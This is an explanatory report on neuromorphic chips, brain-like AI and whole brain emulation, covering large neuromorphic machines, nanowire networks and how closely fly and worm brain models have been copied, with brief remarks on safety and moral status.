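# The safety of brain-like hardware and of machines that copy the human mind

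## What would it mean to duplicate human thinking in hardware?

Proposals to duplicate human thinking in hardware start from the fact that a physical object, the human brain, already does it. Engineers and neuroscientists want to borrow from the brain in very different ways. Some build computer chips whose circuits behave like nerve cells. Others write learning programs based on principles they believe the brain uses. A much smaller group works directly towards copying entire brains into computers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this group has fewer than 500 people worldwide. These efforts share a vocabulary and some of their science, so it is easy to apply an argument about the dangers of one to another where it does not fit.

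### Neurons, synapses and how they change

A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, called neurons. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the electrical charge across a neuron's membrane. When the charge passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, called a spike, which travels along its output fibre to other cells. If the charge falls short, it leaks away. A spiking neuron model adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold, leaving out most other details of the cell. The simplest version, the point neuron, treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage, while more detailed models divide the cell's branches into compartments.

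A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses push the receiving cell strongly towards firing, some barely affect it, and some hold it back. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on forecasting brain copies, puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 170 trillion.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a one-millimetre worm with about 300 neurons. A connectome does not by itself show how fast each neuron fires or how strongly each synapse acts, so even a complete one is still a long way from a working model.

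Plasticity is how synapses and neurons change as a brain learns and remembers. A synapse may strengthen or weaken within seconds according to the spikes that pass through it, and over longer periods neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. One widely used rule adjusts a synapse according to the relative timing of the spikes on its two sides. A connectome records the synapses and neurons at a single moment, usually when the tissue was preserved.

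### Three projects and a hot stove

Suppose a small child touches a hot stove and does not touch one again. A fast circuit pulled her hand back, an inborn response made the heat unpleasant, and plasticity tied that unpleasantness to the sight of the stove. She may also remember the kitchen. The three projects reproduce different parts of this process.

**Neuromorphic hardware** copies the style of the brain's circuits. The field began in the 1980s with Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, who named it. Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) estimated that the brain was a billion times more energy-efficient per operation than the digital technology of the day. He blamed the gap on how engineers used transistors. Digital machines use most of their energy to charge wires, and they switch roughly 10,000 transistors for each operation. The current through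 a transistor rises exponentially with voltage, much as the current through a nerve membrane does, so Mead proposed using this physical behavior to do the computing.

The silicon retina, which his colleague Misha Mahowald developed, shows what he had in mind. Each light sensor is connected to a grid of resistors that averages the light falling on its neighbourhood, and the circuit outputs the difference between the sensor's reading and that average. This makes edges stand out and removes the overall brightness without running a program.

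Later designs range from analog circuits like Mead's to digital chips. Many of them use spikes. A circuit that works only when a spike arrives can otherwise sit idle and save power, as Caballar and Stryker explain in *What is neuromorphic computing?*, written for IBM, which makes such chips. A robot arm with a heat sensor and a neuromorphic chip might therefore pull back from the stove quickly while using little power. Whether it learned to stay away would depend on the network loaded onto the chip, and the same chip could also be used to sort parcels. The term "neuromorphic" describes a machine's circuits, but it tells us very little about what the machine wants, if it wants anything.

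**Brain-like AI** copies the brain's methods of learning and motivation, and can run on ordinary computers. For example, a child who is burned by a stove learns to avoid stoves. Designers would give the machine something that plays the part of pain and a learning rule that links it to the sight of a stove, so the machine would come to avoid stoves for roughly the same reasons as the child. It would have no childhood memories, because it isn't a copy of a particular person, and its designers could leave out the pain or replace it with something quite different.

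The border between brain-like AI and ordinary AI is vague. In *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) recalls that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, carried papers from two separate lines of work: special-purpose silicon circuits and software networks that learn by backpropagation. Backpropagation uses a network's errors to correct its connection weights. The software line grew into present-day AI. Its networks took their name and a few ideas from the brain, but they have "very little in common with actual brain tissue", as Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. The term "brain-like AI" is useful only for systems that borrow much more from the brain, such as its learning rules or inborn drives.

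**Whole brain emulation** copies one brain in working detail. The idea first appeared in science fiction and some preliminary studies. After holding a workshop at Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned it into a research roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*. Their plan was to scan a particular brain, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated world. If it worked, a copy of a woman who had burned her hand on a stove at the age of four would avoid stoves from the moment it started running, and might remember the kitchen where it happened.

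Sandberg and Bostrom separate these achievements into levels of success. At the third level, a model shows brain-like activity, such as the patterns of sleep or waking. At the fourth, it behaves and learns as a typical member of the species does, so it could learn about stoves from scratch. It keeps most of one individual's memories and skills only at the fifth level. The top levels concern whether the copy has experiences and whether it is the same person, and Sandberg and Bostrom mostly leave these questions out of their roadmap.

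In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom bet that people could emulate a brain without fully understanding how it produces intelligence, and this bet matters for nearly every argument about safety. They distinguish between knowing why a piece of brain is organised as it is and knowing how its parts respond to signals. Brain-like AI needs the first kind of knowledge, because nobody can borrow a method without partly understanding it. They suggest that emulation mostly needs the second, and that with enough detail about the parts and the local rules by which they change, intelligence should follow even if nobody can explain how. They concede that some understanding is necessary, if only to know which data to collect.

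Whole brain emulation also requires a level of detail below which the brain's finer workings stop mattering, so that a modeller can replace, for example, the chemistry of a synapse with a simple summary of its effects. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels from spiking networks down to the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

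### Matching outputs and matching causes

In their update of the 2008 roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues keep its central distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood burn that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent a memory, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

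Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x*, which changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it receives the same inputs and starts from nearly the same state. It counts as an emulation if the two systems' states can be paired one-to-one so that *F* is the same rule as the first system's rule *f*. The outputs then agree because of the inner steps rather than a clever choice of *G*.

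Requiring a copy to match a brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy doesn't have to say what the original says at the same moment, as long as the original might have said it.

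How much must a model contain before it qualifies? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report, set these minimum criteria:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapse, constrains its wiring;
- it represents the diversity of cell types;
- its neurons are at least point neurons;
- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

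"Whole brain" means at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume. (The full-length edition says 90 per cent of the neurons, and does not mention volume.)

That list omits plasticity, so read literally, a model could qualify as a minimal emulation even if its synapses never changed. Such a copy of the woman would still avoid stoves, because that lesson is already stored in her wiring, but it would presumably learn nothing lasting from a new hazard.

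This reading is tentative because the project's documents disagree. A table in the full-length edition lists full plasticity, with growth and pruning of connections, under "minimal brain emulation", though the same row also requires much more detailed neuron models and finer timing than the web edition does. A three-page summary, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), includes "how connections change over time" in what an emulation replicates. Schons, who led the project, requires complete growth and pruning for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. Learning is probably meant to be part of a good emulation but not a minimum requirement. Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the minimum does not show whether a model is accurate. So a claim that a laboratory has emulated an animal's brain leaves open whether the copy can learn, and a copy that cannot learn is much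 less capable of either benefit or harm.

Some philosophers would deny that even a perfect emulation duplicates a brain. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper on neuromorphic computers, uses "duplicate" only for a system with the same relevant physical properties and causal processes as the original. In the paper's example, a laptop can run a model of a forest fire without anything burning. A board of matches, set close enough for each to light the next, duplicates the fire on a small scale because heat spreads from match to match. By this standard, duplicating the brain as one detailed model describes it would require moving ions and synapses that respond to dopamine, which no program on a digital computer has.

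The paper treats duplication as more achievable for the brain's computations, where the material matters less. A digital computer typically spreads the strength of one artificial synapse over 32 tiny stores of charge. A memristor, a component whose conductivity changes with the current that flows through it, can hold that strength as one measurable quantity. On this view, an analog chip built from memristors could duplicate a simple neural computation that a conventional computer only simulates. The difference hardly matters for predicting what a machine will do, since behaviour depends on the dynamics, but it may matter a great deal for whether the machine feels anything.

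### Three questions about safety

Whether a neuromorphic chip is dangerous depends almost wholly on the program it runs. For brain-like AI, it depends on the drives that the designers install and on what the system learns from them. For an emulation, it depends on whose brain was copied, how good the copy is, and what happens to a human mind that can run fast or exist in many copies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people hope machines with an architecture like ours would ease the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. That hope may be reasonable for a faithful copy of a decent person, but it does not automatically apply to a machine that learns as people do and has different drives.

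A project that never copies a whole brain may still produce partial brain emulations, which are working models of some part or function of a brain, or the knowledge needed to make them. Sandberg and Bostrom counted the usefulness of partial results for AI among the reasons to pursue the work. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will see that usefulness as a danger.

If the brain is very hard to model, the dangers of a finished human emulation are remote. But a long project also leaves more time for partial results to reach people building other kinds of AI, who can use them before the emulation is finished.

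Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect whole brain emulation to raise the question of whether the machine itself has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake and it can be wronged. The 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report both set ethics aside to concentrate on the technology and don't try to answer this question. A copied person could be harmless to everyone else and still be suffering. The question could arise before anyone successfully copies a human, since a botched copy, or a good copy of a mouse, might already be able to suffer.

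## What can brain-like chips do today?

The largest neuromorphic machines can simulate billions of neurons, and in one recent test a neuromorphic chip used thousands of times less energy than a graphics processor. But these machines still do much less than ordinary AI systems. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), who designed one of the leading chips, acknowledge in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware lag behind mainstream AI.

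### How a neuromorphic chip works

An ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another, so it spends much of its time and energy moving numbers back and forth. A neuromorphic chip spreads its memory among many small processors. Engineers in Dresden and Manchester developed one such chip, SpiNNaker2, which has 152 of these processors, or cores, each with 128 kilobytes of memory beside it. At full load, each core simulates about a thousand neurons.

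A core sends out a spike message only when one of its neurons fires. The basic message is 40 bits long and contains little more than the neuron's identification number. A router in the middle of the chip looks up the number in a table and copies the message to every core or neighbouring chip with a neuron that should receive it.

The receiving core then updates the neuron's voltage, often with a spiking neuron model called the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, used the following version to run the wiring of a fruit fly's brain on Intel's Loihi 2 chips:

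dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τ

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *v₀* is its resting voltage (set to 0), and *g* is the input. The constant τ (20 milliseconds) determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *v* passes a threshold of 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to 0, and it does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

Suppose a heat sensor gives one such neuron a steady input of 10 millivolts. In a step of 5 milliseconds, the voltage moves a quarter of the way (5/20) from its present value towards 10:

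| Time (ms) | Voltage (mV) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The input begins |
| 5 | 2.5 | The voltage rises |
| 10 | 4.4 | It rises more slowly as the leak grows |
| 15 | 5.8 | |
| 20 | 6.8 | It is just below the threshold |
| 25 | 7.6 | The neuron fires and resets to 0 |

With much finer time steps, the voltage crosses the threshold at about 24 milliseconds. The neuron then starts again and fires roughly 38 times a second for as long as the heat lasts. If the heat stops after 10 milliseconds, the voltage drops from 4.4 to 3.3 and then to 2.5, and the neuron never fires. A steady input of 6 millivolts never makes it fire, because the voltage cannot climb above 6.

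In the fly model, the input is less regular. Each incoming spike adds to *g* in proportion to the strength of the synapse, and the addition fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. With these values, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if the synapse's strength is at least about 162 on the model's scale. Most of the fly's synapses are below 100, so a neuron usually needs several spikes close together to fire.

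### Where the energy saving comes from

A chip of this kind saves energy by moving less data and by doing very little work for neurons that aren't firing. If one neuron in a hundred fires in a given millisecond, the chip sends messages for that neuron only. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs most AI today, works best on large, regular blocks of numbers and saves much less energy when most neurons are inactive. SpiNNaker2 also lowers the voltage and clock speed of its cores when they have little to do, and its baseline power is under a quarter of a watt.

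The saving therefore depends on how often the network's neurons fire. In their fly simulation, Wang and colleagues found that the chips' speed advantage over conventional hardware grew as the neurons fired less often. A network whose neurons fired at nearly every step would lose much of the benefit.

*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives one of the clearer measurements of energy use. A single SpiNNaker2 chip completed the paper's simulations with 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, while a consumer GPU needed 15 to 18 joules, about 20,000 times as much or more. But moving data on and off the SpiNNaker2 system took ten to a hundred times more energy than on the conventional machines, so the overall advantage was smaller. This overhead will matter little for a chip that sits beside a sensor and works for hours, but a chip that constantly exchanges data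 with an ordinary computer may lose most of its energy savings.

A similar problem appears when engineers join many chips together. According to *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), signals between separately packaged chips are slow and use so much energy that they can cancel most of the energy saved inside each chip. The delays also disturb learning rules that depend on the exact timing of spikes. To avoid this, the team mounted 64 chips on a single disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The system simulates up to 150 million neurons on about 100 watts.

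### The largest machines

By late 2026 at least three machines had room for more than a billion simulated neurons. This table lists them with DarwinWafer:

| Machine | Neurons | Power | What its builders report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | up to 5 billion | not given | in operation since April 2025 |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang University | over 2 billion | 2,000 watts in typical use | a language model; simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains |
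| Hala Point, Intel | 1.15 billion | up to 2,600 watts | speed and efficiency tests on artificial networks |
| DarwinWafer, Zhejiang University | 150 million | 100 watts | simulations of zebrafish and mouse brains |

The Dresden machine has 35,000 SpiNNaker2 chips, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). It is half the size of the full design described in eeNews Europe's *World's largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. The university suggests uses in smart cities and self-driving cars but reports no results for either. Its spin-off company, also called SpiNNcloud, sells smaller versions. Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, has one with about 175 million neurons, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System*. SpiNNcloud (2025) announced another, with over 393 million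 neurons, for a shared American research facility. The company plans a successor chip, SpiNNext, and claims a 78-fold gain in efficiency for it.

Hala Point dates from April 2024, and Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing* still presents it as the world's largest neuromorphic system, although systems in Dresden and Zhejiang now have more neurons. Intel (2024) reported that it could perform over 15 trillion simple operations per second for each watt while running a conventional neural network, matching or beating GPU-based systems. According to a footnote, engineers fed random noise to a network with nine-tenths of its connections removed and only a tenth of its neurons active at a time. The test therefore shows that the machine can run a sparse network using little energy, but the network wasn't doing anything useful. Intel has better evidence for smaller jobs, citing published work in which Loihi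 chips solved some optimisation problems and ran some trained networks with a hundredth of the energy of conventional processors.

Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" version of the DeepSeek language model that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems. The university gives no test scores, so it is hard to compare this version with the same model on GPUs. The reasoning ability comes from the DeepSeek model, not from the chips' resemblance to a brain.

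None of these machines comes near the brain's efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Hala Point's maximum power per neuron is nearly 10,000 times the brain's. Part of the gap exists because Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does, but its neurons are also much simpler than real ones.

### Why a monkey's neuron count does not give a monkey's abilities

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count to that of an owl's brain, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's count approaches that of a macaque. These counts measure only how many neurons each machine can hold. Hala Point contains none of the circuits an owl uses to hunt, and Intel says it did not intend the machine for modelling brains.

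Brain-like machines fall short even as storage, because they have too little room for connections between neurons. At full capacity, Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron. A fruit fly has about 360, and a human has about 2,000, based on an estimate of 170 trillion synapses in total. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier example, IBM's TrueNorth, which fitted a million neurons on a chip by limiting each to 256 inputs.

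Their own fly simulation shows how quickly real wiring fills a chip. A Loihi 2 chip can hold roughly a million neurons, and the fly has only about 140,000. Yet the simulation occupied 12 chips, even after the researchers merged 50 million synapses into 15 million connections by combining parallel ones. Most of the fly's neurons have modest numbers of connections, but a few receive input from more than 10,000 others, and each core has very little memory for storing them.

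*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) treats the fly run as strong evidence that such chips are becoming able to support realistic wiring at this scale. That seems fair, but the wiring was almost the only part that came from the fly. Every neuron followed the same equation with nearly the same constants. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex, by contrast, uses hundreds of different neuron models. The simulated synapses in the fly run also had fixed strengths, so the simulated brain could not learn.

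The researchers tested the simulation by stimulating about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, which set off activity in a few hundred others. They then compared the firing rates with those of the same model on an ordinary computer. This was a sensible way to check that the chips ran the model correctly, but it doesn't tell us whether the model behaves like a fly. (How well anyone has copied animal brains is the subject of the next section.)

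The mouse brain simulation on DarwinWafer is a weaker result. It has 9.5 million neurons and 500 million synapses, or about 53 synapses per neuron. Zhu and colleagues judged it by comparing the simulated connections with the biological ones. They found a rank correlation of 0.645, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank order, and call this a moderate similarity. The test did not require the model to do anything a mouse does, and they report no behaviour.

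Many of these omissions are deliberate. An engineer designing a low-power parcel sorter, for example, has no reason to copy a macaque's fear of snakes. Christian Mayr, who leads the science behind SpiNNaker2, says in Sandia National Laboratories' *Neuromorphic computing for nuclear deterrence solutions* that he has found out which of the brain's features are worth imitating in an efficient machine and which are better left out.

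### Learning without retraining

Some developers hope to copy the brain's ability to keep learning. Today's large AI models mostly learn during an expensive training phase, and their developers train them again to add a lot of new knowledge. Intel argues that a language model that kept learning on neuromorphic hardware could save gigawatt-hours of electricity by avoiding repeated training, though it describes this as future research. The Darwin chips can adjust synapses while they run, but Zhu and colleagues list richer learning of this kind as future work.

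Flourish, a company that raised 500 million dollars in June 2026, wants to find the brain's "core algorithm", presumably a general method of learning that the brain uses for many different tasks. The company's main claims are about lower power use and continual learning, which is learning that continues after a system enters use. If such an algorithm exists, it might run on ordinary computers, so the project is closer to brain-like AI than to neuromorphic hardware. Flourish has not yet published a working system, so outsiders cannot test either claim. Its funding shows that some investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the algorithm exists or that anyone is close to finding it.

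### Nanowire networks

All the machines in the table above use chips that engineers designed transistor by transistor. Some researchers want to let brain-like hardware assemble itself. They put a drop of liquid full of tiny metal wires on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into a random tangle. Each junction where two wires cross acts as a memristor. Electrical signals can change how well a junction conducts and can break or reconnect a wire, which gives the network a crude form of plasticity.

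Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, asked whether safety researchers should worry about these networks. They compared the human brain, a nanowire network and the A100, a GPU from the chip company Nvidia:

| | Human brain | Nanowire network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 86 billion neurons | 160 million junctions | 54 billion transistors |
| Connections per unit | 7,000 | 4 | 4 |
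| Fastest signals per second | 338 | 1 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Joules per operation | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

On these numbers, a nanowire network uses a hundredth of the GPU's energy per operation. The comparison is rough because Rager and Webster had energy data only for single pulses, not for repeated signals, and they converted synaptic operations into computer arithmetic at a rate taken from one task, recognizing handwritten digits. The table also shows that each junction connects to only four others, which limits the network's resemblance to a brain.

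Rager's summary of *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* concludes that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional chips, because nanowire devices are hard to manufacture and industry already invests heavily in conventional chips. The paper adds technical obstacles: nobody had a way to train such a network purely by changing its junctions and wires, and existing networks had mostly short-term memory. Rager and Webster thought long-term memory would be more concerning, because a device that kept what it learned could build on it.

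They also worried that these devices would be hard to inspect. Every drop of wires dries into a different pattern, so there is no blueprint, and an explanation of one device may not fit the next. Researchers can read signals only through a limited number of electrodes at the edges. In a method called reservoir computing, they treat the tangle as a black box. They feed in a signal, record the output, and train only a simple program that interprets it. This method can recognise images without anyone knowing which paths through the tangle produced the result.

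Rager and Webster doubt that simulating the tangle on an ordinary computer would let researchers understand it. They argue that simulating a large physical system is often infeasible, and that researchers would need new methods to interpret even a perfect simulation. They are probably right about large networks. They also suggest that when engineers train a nanowire device with a separate digital model, that model could serve as a reference for understanding the device.

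If self-assembly became cheap enough for hobbyists, governments would also find the technology harder to monitor. Rager and Webster say that kits for home production would increase their concern, though they accept that the manufacturing may prove difficult and expensive.

Neuromorphic hardware has grown a great deal since 2023, but mostly in designed chips. Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and the Dresden machine all appeared after the paper and use conventional transistors. Work on storing and processing data in the same place has also advanced. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports on a Peking University chip that does both in a single memory array. The team compared it with the A100, the same GPU that Rager and Webster used. The "up to" in the title suggests that 478 is the best case.

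This growth makes their worry about inspection less pressing for today's machines. On SpiNNaker2, for example, an operator can send a message that reads any memory address on any chip, and so can recover a network's connection strengths exactly. That is a large advantage over a tangle of wires. But it is still difficult to understand what the network has learned, as it is for ordinary AI. In 2023 Rager and Webster knew of no research on interpreting networks that compute with spikes.

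### Processors made of living neurons

A few groups use real neurons instead of imitating them. In August 2026 the National University of Singapore, the data-centre operator DayOne and the Australian company Cortical Labs unveiled a server rack with about 16 million human neurons, grown from stem cells on 20 electrode chips. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that the cells last about six months and that the rack draws 800 to 1,000 watts, including the equipment that keeps them alive. Per neuron, that is over 20 times Hala Point's maximum power, although a living neuron is far more complex than a simulated one. The rack's builders have published no benchmarks. At Princeton, researchers grew tens of thousands of neurons around a three-dimensional mesh of electrodes and trained an algorithm to read their activity. The system could distinguish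 electrical signals by their timing or spatial arrangement, according to *Princeton scientists integrate living neurons into a computer for energy-efficient AI* (2026), but it is still a very long way from a useful computer.

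## How well have animal brains been copied?

Nobody has yet copied an animal's brain well enough for the copy to behave like the animal. The best attempt is a model of a fruit fly's brain that predicts fairly well which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several worms and flies, but only small pieces of mammal brains.

### The worm

Biologists published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, yet it explores its surroundings, learns to connect smells with experiences, and coordinates with other worms when they feed. No one has copied its brain yet, so a wiring diagram alone is probably not enough to copy a brain.

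In the 2010s the OpenWorm project combined the diagram with models of the worm's body and of its ion channels, the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell. BAAIWorm, a later model from Chinese researchers, added a closed loop for locomotion, in which the simulated neurons move the body and the movement changes their sensory input. Schons calls both projects remarkable given their small budgets, but says the resulting behaviour is limited and often inaccurate.

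More money might have helped, but worm neurons also communicate in ways that the wiring diagram leaves out. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread, and attributes this to signals that travel outside the synapses. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the worm's neurons do not fire spikes, so the usual spiking neuron models don't fit them.

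### A fly brain built from its wiring

The fruit fly has hundreds of times more neurons than the worm, yet a model based on its wiring has done better. In October 2024 a group called the FlyWire Consortium published the complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. To make such a map, researchers stain the brain with heavy metals, slice it thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first version of this map the corrections took 33 person-years, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

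Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model of about 127,400 neurons. Each neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, with the same constants as in the Loihi 2 simulation described in the previous section. The map supplies the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. Each neuron excites or inhibits the next one depending on which chemical it is predicted to release. The team adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which is the same throughout the model.

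The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical connections between some of them, and the slower chemical signals that act over longer distances. It doesn't simulate hunger or any other internal state, and its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them.

The main test concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, fired. It did in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

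They then compared the model with living flies. They took 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region, switched on each type in the model, and recorded whether MN9 fired. In real flies they switched on the same types with light and looked for movement of the proboscis:

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

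Press reports disagree about how accurate the model is. Futurism reported that it predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, and Human Progress quotes the same claim. The paper reports that 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The 95 per cent figure most likely comes from this table, where 101 of the 106 predictions were right.

Both numbers make the model look somewhat better than it is, because most types of neuron don't move the proboscis. A model that always predicted "no extension" would have been right 92 times out of 106, or 87 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84 per cent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with one false alarm, which is more informative and a good result for such a simple model. But all these predictions concern particular circuits and the responses they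 trigger, so none of the percentages measures how closely a simulated fly would behave like a real one.

Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts.

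The grooming test was harder to pass just by counting connections. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons suppress the second group. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested that explanation in real flies.

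The failures have plausible explanations too. Switching on a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom probably works by silencing another neuron that normally blocks feeding, and in the model that second neuron is already silent. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on a slow chemical messenger that the model lacks. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever background inhibition or chemical signals of this kind matter a lot.

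The model meets several of the minimum criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, but it falls short on the diversity of cell types. Like the Loihi 2 simulation, it also cannot learn.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. He called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

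The technical account that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. Eon joined the Shiu model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. For example, when virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae, the program stimulates touch neurons in the brain model and runs the model for 15 milliseconds. If the activity reaches certain descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, the program makes the body groom. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

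The brain model thus determined when the simulated fly groomed, but controllers in the body software worked out how to move the legs. The controllers for walking had been trained to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of them. Its staff also used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons that a fly has, and set by hand how strongly each one affected the body. The visual activity in the video came from a separate model and had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

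Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a few written rules, such as grooming when there is dust and eating when there is sugar, could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports brain emulation, argues that the body software can hide the brain model's errors. For example, the walking controller may still turn a badly timed signal from the brain model into a normal step.

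These objections seem right about the video, which added almost nothing to the evidence for the Shiu model because a much worse brain model could have produced similar behaviour. The objections don't refute the model itself, whose predictions about grooming and feeding had already passed tests in living flies.

Brunton and colleagues made the same point with an experiment. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body and called the result a digital sphinx. Signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network took the activity of the worm's motor neurons as input and controlled the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, until the legs moved like a real fly's.

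The sphinx, which joined a worm's brain to a six-legged body, walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can hardly contain instructions for using six of them. All the learning happened in the network that controlled the legs, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. In its assessment, the journal eLife calls the evidence for their basic claim solid but asks for more extensive analyses.

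It is less clear how closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also joined its components by reinforcement learning, whereas Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand. On either account, the fly's ability to walk came from outside the connectome. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should check whether a randomly wired brain could produce the same behaviour. Shiu's 2024 paper included such a check for feeding, but Eon did not report one for the virtual fly.

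A brain model that relies partly on training can still be useful. Eon used a visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues that takes its connections from the fly's wiring and its remaining settings from training on a visual task. According to Preserving Hope, the model's predictions matched recordings of real neurons across dozens of experiments. This is far better evidence of an accurate copy than lifelike movement, because the researchers compared activity inside the model with activity inside a fly.

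The Carboncopies Foundation wants claimed emulations to pass tests of whether they reproduce specific features of the original brain. For example, a fly's internal compass is a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful copy should have the same moving patch, and a copy of one particular fly should also have that fly's memories. Such tests are possible but slow. Schons estimates that recordings with single-cell resolution cover only about 1 per cent of a fly's neurons, so most of a model's activity can't be checked against recordings from a real fly.

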